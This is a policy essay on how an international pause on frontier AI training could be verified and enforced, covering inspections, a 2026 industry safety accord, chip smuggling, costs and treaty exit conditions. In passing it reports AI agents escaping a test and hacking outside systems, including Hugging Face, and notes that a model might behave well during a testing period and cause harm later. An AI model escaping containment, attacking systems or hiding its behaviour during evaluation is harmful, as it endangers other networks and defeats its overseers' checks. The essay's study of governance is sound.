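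Inspectors would therefore have to look for the people and experiments behind an idea. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to this research. Most new AI techniques need testing on many chips to show whether they work, so experiments leave traces in data centres. Inspectors could review the code for permitted training runs, where an unfamiliar technique would suggest that someone had done forbidden research. Police could use search warrants, and intelligence agencies could watch for researchers who suddenly stop publishing. Some of these enforcement methods are not ready for use, and a democracy might reject others even if they worked, because monitoring what scientists think about and write to one another restricts freedom far more than counting chips does.

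The growing use of AI in research could help inspectors somewhat, because some of the work that people did in their heads now runs in data centres, where someone could monitor it. But an agent developing a forbidden algorithm would still look much like one writing ordinary software. To tell them apart, inspectors would have to read detailed records, which would again expose the operator's other business.

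Interviews resemble the questions that health officers put to ships' captains. They need little technology, and an engineer or a building technician may know about a project that satellites can't see. The MIRI draft would also protect and reward whistleblowers. But employees may stay silent out of loyalty or fear, especially in a country that could imprison them for talking. And honest answers help only if somebody acts on them, which Marseille's health office failed to do in 1720.

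#### Evaluators inside companies

An embedded evaluator would combine several of these methods, much as the resident officers of 1652 were supposed to do. Amodei wants outside organisations such as METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, to check that companies follow their own safety commitments and to report incidents. They would examine training in progress as well as finished models. Anthropic committed to this in September and had begun working with evaluators by November.

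Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Bank supervisors, however, have government backing and can penalise a bank that ignores them. METR's staff would enter a company by invitation, and until legislation changes that, the company could end the arrangement. The evaluators would also see nearly everything of commercial value. A company might accept this from a neutral organisation, but a government would be unlikely to accept it from a rival's inspectors. Embedding is therefore better suited to pacing AI development within one country than to enforcing a halt between hostile countries. It could still support a treaty if each country had evaluators it trusted and the other side could check their findings by different means.

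### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads or senior executives of six companies, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The title is misleading, because Trump had started using "super intelligence" to mean AI in general and signed an order that day telling federal agencies to do the same. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

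- The company monitors what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. It should also make sure that they do not break into other systems.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company acts.

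The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. The accord mentions that governments might later turn the measures into law, but it creates no legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Duball wrote in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States was keeping to self-regulation.

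These layers are sensible, but they have little to do with a pause. Mascellino mentions no limit on training, no deadline and no penalty. He also does not explain who would choose the external auditor, how much the auditor could see or whether anyone would publish the findings. If the company chose and paid the auditor, the audits could give it an excuse to relax, as the surgeon's reports did for Marseille's health office. The accord also leaves out Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and CoreWeave, which own much of the hardware that OpenAI and Anthropic rent.

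The accord's internal layers depend on executives acting on safety warnings. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) notes that the *New York Times* reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems. The best argument for the accord's fourth layer is that a board committee that received such warnings directly might have acted on them. But directors also answer to shareholders, and the accord gives no one outside the company the power to overrule them.

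Even supporters of the accord reacted differently. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, said that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety, while Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start". In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed the accord as in many ways a positive step but thought that it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Amodei later described the accord as advocating steps similar to his embedded evaluators. That overstates the similarity, because an auditor can assess a company's controls on occasional visits, without the continuous access that he wants evaluators to have.

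### The US–China incident channel

Four days before the accord, at the end of a state visit by Xi Jinping, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists the channel in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). The two governments also established an AI Dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November 2026.

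The list covers all of this in three sentences. It does not define an incident, set a time limit for reporting one or require either government to answer the other's questions. It also does not specify whether reports would stay confidential, or who would send and receive them. It is unclear whether the governments would have to report incidents at all, because Amodei calls the channel an incident reporting hotline but the Chinese text provides only for a means of communication. By comparison, the International Health Regulations set a test for which events a government must report and a deadline for reporting them.

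The channel could still be useful before the two governments agree on any of these points. If American AI agents escaped from a test and attacked Chinese networks, as OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, officials in Beijing might take it for a military operation. American officials could quickly call to explain what had happened and help both sides stop the attack. Either government would have good reason to make such a call, because silence could lead to retaliation. The military crisis agreement that the two armed forces promised to conclude as soon as possible would serve a similar purpose.

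An outbreak notice works partly because disease threatens the government that reports it as well as its neighbours, and doctors abroad can often help. A secret training run threatens others, but its sponsors expect to gain from it and may not believe in the threat. A government breaking a pause would have little reason to use the channel unless it thought the other side was about to find out. Scher and colleagues nevertheless recommend starting with transparency and confidence-building measures, and adding inspections and limits as political support grows. Arms control developed in a similar order. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline in June 1963 and signed a treaty against most nuclear tests that August. The treaty left out underground tests because the two sides could not agree on how to detect them.

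## Evasion, cost and political support in AI restrictions so far

No government has yet enforced a pause on AI training, so the best evidence about how people would respond comes from narrower restrictions. People have evaded both the US limits on exports of advanced AI chips to China, in place since October 2022, and Italy's block on ChatGPT, which lasted about four weeks in 2023.

### Smuggled chips

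By the end of 2025 smugglers had probably brought computing power equal to about 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). That would be roughly a third of China's AI compute and 3% of the world's.

Epoch AI estimated the number of AI chips smuggled into China in two ways, one based on chips leaving legal trade and the other on sales within China. For the first, it added up 12 cases from indictments and news reports, which came to about 280,000 H100 equivalents. It then lowered this figure to allow for false allegations and chips that never arrived, and raised it to allow for undetected smuggling. For the second, it multiplied the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each might handle. The combined estimate averages the two.

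Two earlier estimates came from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and from an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk.

| Estimate | Period | Central figure | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 only | 140,000 chips | 20,000–800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | To the end of 2025 | 452,000 H100 equivalents | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI, export side | To the end of 2025 | 530,000 H100 equivalents | 180,000–1.6 million |
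| Epoch AI, sales in China | To the end of 2025 | 700,000 H100 equivalents | 230,000–2.3 million |
| Epoch AI, combined | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100 equivalents | 290,000–1.6 million |

The estimates agree partly because they are related. ChinaTalk's analyst started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI modelled its count of sellers on the CNAS method. CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for banned chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, but it called these data patchy and probably unreliable. Epoch AI's export-side estimate also depends most on a guess, that about 25% of smuggling is detected, which is based on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

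Customs records provide a more independent check. For 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The gap does not prove smuggling, because customs offices can classify the same goods differently, but large-scale smuggling would likely produce one.

American prosecutors brought four main cases between November 2025 and October 2026. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) counts eleven people charged over about $974 million in chips, servers and payments. The largest case, at $510 million, is against people linked to Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), an American server maker. The others concern a reseller in California ($300 million), a company near Houston ($160 million) and one in Tampa ($3.9 million).

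On 8 December 2026 prosecutors added a Chinese executive, Shuwei Sam Shao, to the Supermicro case. They allege that he coordinated shipments to China and that some of the servers went to customers with military ties (The Korea Times, *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China*, 2026). Prosecutors believe he was acting for Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company (PBS News, *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips*, 2026). No court has ruled on these allegations.

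The new charges also mean that Epoch AI's estimate may count some servers twice. In April, Epoch AI treated the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases as separate, but some of the same servers may appear in both. Together, the two cases made up about nine tenths of the estimated 280,000 H100 equivalents.

The published figures stop at the end of 2025. Since then, smuggling may have fallen because the United States loosened its controls and several large smuggling operations were broken up, but Epoch AI was unsure how many chips now reach China legally. China still remains far behind in AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that about 72% of new AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Export controls explain only part of that gap, because American companies also have far more money to spend. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI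 and Anthropic combined.

A leak of this size may be tolerable when the aim is to keep a lead over a rival, but it would be disastrous for a halt. If 660,000 H100s ran together at peak speed, they could perform 10²⁴ operations, the training limit in MIRI's draft treaty, in about 25 minutes, and 1% of them could do so in less than two days.

There might be much less evasion under a treaty that included China. Selling the banned chips is legal inside China, so American officials now get no help from China, just as the Habsburgs got none from the Ottomans before the Ottomans introduced quarantines. As a treaty member, China could police its own market, but it would do so only while its government wanted the treaty to work.

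### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on 1 April 2023 over privacy concerns, and lifted the ban in late April after OpenAI responded to them. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, used the ban to measure how much programmers depended on the chatbot. They followed more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, in Italy, Austria, France and Spain. They compared four working days after the ban with the same weekdays a week earlier, then subtracted the change in the other three countries from the change in Italy. This removes the effect of anything that influenced all four countries equally, such as the approach of Easter.

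Overall output hardly changed, although Italians resolved fewer of the problems that people had reported in their code. Less experienced users, defined only as those who had opened an account in 2017 or later, produced slightly more without ChatGPT. The ban raised the share of them who did some productive work on the site on an average day by about two percentage points, from a base of about 23%. Project owners also accepted more of their proposed changes. One possible reason is that the ChatGPT of 2023 gave beginners faulty code that took time to fix. The result for accepted changes remained statistically significant after a correction for testing many outcomes at once, but the increase in output looked much less certain.

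An earlier version of the paper, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), reported a much more dramatic result, a fall of about 50% in Italian programmers' output in the first two working days of the ban. That figure covered only software releases by users who had listed an employer or other organisation, and those users published a release on about 2% of days. Their total activity did not fall. Another study of the ban, *Beyond Code* (2025), found an 8.7% drop in productivity, so the effect on output remains in dispute.

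The evidence of evasion is more consistent. On the first working day of the ban, Italian searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, rose by 52 points on Google's 100-point scale. Over the week, they were about 21 points higher than expected. The number of people using a harder-to-block connection to Tor, an anonymity network, rose by about 9%. The data in Kreitmeir and Raschky's *Beyond Code* do not show how many people used a VPN or whether they used it to reach ChatGPT, but searches returned to normal once the ban ended.

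Italy's experience is weak evidence about a pause on training. The ban covered one product for a few weeks, other AI tools remained available, and users could get round it from home. A company trying to evade a pause would need thousands of chips. But the episode suggests that a moratorium would be much harder to enforce if it also restricted the models that people already use.

### Who would pay for a pause

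The companies building the largest data centres would lose the most money from a pause. Early in 2026 Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Meta told investors that they would spend about $500 billion between them that year, much of it on AI. Amazon's share was about $200 billion. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Their chips could still run existing models during a pause, so they would not lose the whole investment, but they have built for growth that a pause would prevent.

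Under a pause, chip makers would lose orders, some builders and laboratory staff would lose their jobs, and savers would lose money. Anthropic's shares have traded on the Nasdaq since 19 November 2026, which gives many more people a financial reason to oppose a pause.

Critics of a pause also object that people would have to wait longer for better medicines and cheaper services. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that people would die if AI were slowed, and called deaths that AI could have prevented a form of murder. Forecasts of the economic benefits vary widely. In 2023 Goldman Sachs estimated that AI could raise world output by 7% over ten years, while in 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated a gain of about 1% for the United States. Both forecasts predate today's models and include benefits from AI that people could keep using during a pause.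 The loss from a pause would be what new models would have added beyond existing ones, which nobody knows how to measure.

Supporters of a pause mainly cite the catastrophe it might prevent. In a 2023 survey led by Katja Grace of 2,778 AI researchers, half of those who answered put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 5% or more.

About 62 million people die each year. For a rough calculation, suppose that advanced AI would eventually prevent half of those deaths, so that a year's delay would lead to 31 million deaths that AI would have prevented. With about 8.2 billion people alive, the delay would break even if it reduced the chance of extinction by about 0.4 percentage points. Whether to favour a pause therefore depends on a guess about how much a year of extra safety research would reduce that chance, since no experiment has measured it. Counting future generations makes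 the case for a pause stronger, but the delay could increase the risk if it allowed a less careful country to build the first dangerous system.

Interested parties would supply many of the cost estimates. AI companies and their investors would have good reason to publish large figures before anyone could check them. The figures for India's losses from the 1994 plague scare came partly from early newspaper reports and were still circulating years later.

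Governments paid far less compensation for past quarantines. Ragusa's Senate gave the cloth merchant Ivan Findela less than two thirds of what he claimed for his burned stock. Taiwan paid people $147 each after quarantine in 2003. Even if all 131,000 people quarantined had received it, the total would have been about $19 million, less than Amazon planned to spend in an average hour of 2026.

### Public opinion

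In late September 2026 the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research polled 2,140 American adults, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. The poll found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, while 8% thought it was developing too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

The 64% does not necessarily show support for a pause. Labow reports no question about one, and a person who thinks AI is moving too fast may want protection for jobs or fewer data centres nearby. The figure also does not show what people would give up for a slowdown, whether they would want one if China did not slow down, or whether the issue would change their vote. A 2025 poll for the Future of Life Institute came closer to measuring support for a pause. It also produced a figure of 64%, in this case for Americans who thought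 nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe, or ever, but the institute was campaigning for a ban at the time.

Other answers in the AP-NORC poll suggest that voters worry less than politicians about losing an AI race with China. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while fewer than half said the same about competing with China. Neither party had a clear advantage on AI, and 39% of adults trusted neither to handle it well. A pause might therefore attract support from voters in both parties, although opinion could split once one party adopted the idea.

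### Trump, China and Amodei

President Trump has resisted slowing AI development because he fears China would gain an advantage. Ortutay and Sanders report that 67% of Americans disapproved of his handling of AI, but he can refuse to negotiate a pause regardless of public opinion.

The Chinese government has supported control over AI in official statements without endorsing a pause. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, the government called for AI to always remain under human control, but it opposed efforts to obstruct other countries' development of AI. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, set a target of more than 90% adoption of AI devices and agents by 2030. The following month, Chinese standards officials published a safety framework that included loss of human control among the risks.

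A pause on training need not conflict with the adoption target, because people could keep using existing models. But China has about a tenth of the world's AI compute, so its leaders could see a freeze as a way to make the American lead permanent. They would probably want access to chips or models in return for agreeing.

In a social media post on 6 December 2026, quoted in International Business Times' *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (2026), Amodei opposed a pause by Anthropic or the American industry alone but backed "a truly global, verifiable pause that included China". He thought the chances of one were very low, "particularly the chances of keeping it in place for an extended period". In November he had called pausing undesirable as well as infeasible, so his remaining objection to a global pause seems to be mainly practical.

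Amodei considers a global slowdown more realistic. Democracies would regulate their own companies, and export controls, better laboratory security and action against distillation would hold China back. He also expects the Chinese government to slow AI somewhat because the technology threatens the Communist Party politically. Amodei has an interest in these measures because they would help Anthropic against its Chinese competitors, though that does not make them wrong.

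News reports disagree about which policy Amodei thought would gain time for safety research. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026), a Reuters story, says that a global pause could give safety researchers at least an extra year or two. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026) attributes the extra time to the slowdown measures. If those measures could gain as much time as a pause, there would be less reason to attempt a pause, which is harder to agree on.

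### Promises that companies dropped

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic committed to stop training more capable models if its safety measures could not keep up. It dropped this unilateral commitment in February 2026. Its leaders argued that if one company stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace.

OpenAI has also weakened its promises. In 2023 it pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured to research on controlling superintelligent AI, but it disbanded the team responsible less than a year later. In April 2025 it reserved the right to relax its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable protections. The argument about competitors is reasonable, but it also shows that voluntary pledges offer little assurance once they become hard to keep.

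On 30 November 2026 Anthropic adopted a much smaller commitment, to wait 14 days before using a new model to help build the next one. The Express Tribune reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk have endorsed Amodei's call for a slowdown. Their support would be more convincing if they backed a law that bound their own companies too.

### Would a pause need oppressive policing?

Some critics think that only a very intrusive global authority could enforce a long pause. As training methods improved, inspectors would have to watch ever smaller computers and eventually the researchers themselves. If a country refused to join, the others might have to choose between giving up and using force. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, accepted the use of force in a 2023 *Time* article, writing that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre in an airstrike.

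Supporters reply that inspectors could start with a few chip factories and large data centres. States already admit inspectors to nuclear and chemical plants, and these inspections have not required surveillance of ordinary citizens. The registration threshold in MIRI's draft is far above what a household owns. Continuing to develop advanced AI also carries a risk to freedom, because governments could use it to monitor their citizens.

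These replies are convincing for a pause of a few years but weaker for one lasting decades, because that threshold would have to keep falling. The Habsburg monarchy maintained its cordon with paid informers, forced labour and orders to shoot. An AI inspectorate would not need all of these, but the research ban in MIRI's draft would already restrict what scientists may study and share. A government that cares about civil liberties therefore has a good reason to prefer a short pause and to write limits on searches and surveillance into the treaty.

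### Would capabilities jump afterwards?

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argued in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023) that a pause on training would probably not stop companies from improving hardware. When the pause ended, developers could resume training with much more computing power, and capabilities might advance too quickly for anyone to adapt. During the pause, safety researchers would have no new models to study.

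The first training run after a two-year pause could be equivalent to one about 100 times larger than the last run before it. At the rate Epoch AI measured, the capacity of the largest data centre would grow about elevenfold in that time. If the computation needed for a given ability also kept falling by two thirds a year, each chip would achieve nine times as much.

This is close to a worst case, because companies would have less reason to build huge data centres if they could not use them for training, and most new methods need experiments that a pause could restrict. Members of a treaty could also limit chip production and lift the training cap in stages. They might raise it tenfold, then study the resulting models for a year before deciding on the next increase.

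Belrose's objection is therefore strongest against a pause that stops only training and ends all at once. Lifting the pause in stages would be safer but harder to enforce, because inspectors would still have to restrain companies after the public had heard that the pause was over. Denver and San Francisco had similar trouble in 1918 and 1919, when officials brought back restrictions after people had already celebrated their end.

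### When to lift the limits

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) asks how members of an agreement should decide that a limit on training compute is no longer necessary. Finke assumes the agreement is between the NATO countries and China, with some less advanced countries outside it. Finke examined eight precedents, mostly arms-control and environmental treaties, and found that none set conditions for ending the whole agreement once it had achieved its purpose. Most dealt instead with members that wanted to leave early.

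Finke grades seven ways of ending or relaxing the limits. One criterion is accuracy, meaning that the limits would loosen only when the danger had fallen, even if companies tried to game the test. Another is verifiability, meaning that every member can see that the condition has been met. Finke also considers how much freedom each option leaves to governments and whether earlier treaties have used it successfully.

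| Way of ending or relaxing the limits | Accuracy | Verifiability | Freedom for governments | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition for ending | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
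| Enough progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions that members write later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

Finke recommends combining several of these. The limits would apply for five years while a new organisation drafted conditions for relaxing them. The conditions would have to cover catastrophic misuse, severe social disruption and AI that escapes human control. If the members could not agree on the conditions in time, they could extend the limits for two years or let them end.

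Quarantine's fixed term worked because waiting revealed whether a traveller was infected. Five years without new frontier models would reveal much less about whether the next one was safe. Researchers would have to find that out through their own work, and might not do so before the five years ended. Anthropic's 14-day wait is closer to a quarantine if its staff use the time to test the new model, but a model could still behave well for two weeks and cause harm later.

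A fixed term still has practical advantages. In a German experiment during Covid-19, people were more willing to accept a lockdown if it would be shorter. A deadline would also force governments to review the evidence. But companies that expected the limits to end could stockpile chips and prepare their largest training runs, making a jump more likely when the limits ended. They could also time their lobbying to the deadline. A five-year term would include at least one American presidential election, so the government that voted on an extension might not be the one that had agreed to the limits.

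If AI limits were lifted only after a period without incidents, a single new incident could restart the wait, as a new cholera case did for the pilgrims at al-Tur. Finke warns that someone who wanted to keep the limits could deliberately cause one. Even a long period without incidents would provide little evidence about more powerful systems that nobody had yet built.

Finke would let a member withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. That is about the shortest time anyone has taken to build a frontier data centre, so members could respond before a country outside the agreement caught up. The notice period works less well if the United States or China withdraws, because either could resume training in existing data centres as soon as it ended.

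Finke's plan is weakest when its members cannot agree. A government that wanted to resume development could block the new conditions, refuse an extension and wait for the limits to expire, without showing that it was safe to lift them. Members could prevent this by keeping the limits in force until they agreed on a replacement, but then any member could prolong the pause indefinitely, and some governments would refuse to join on those terms.
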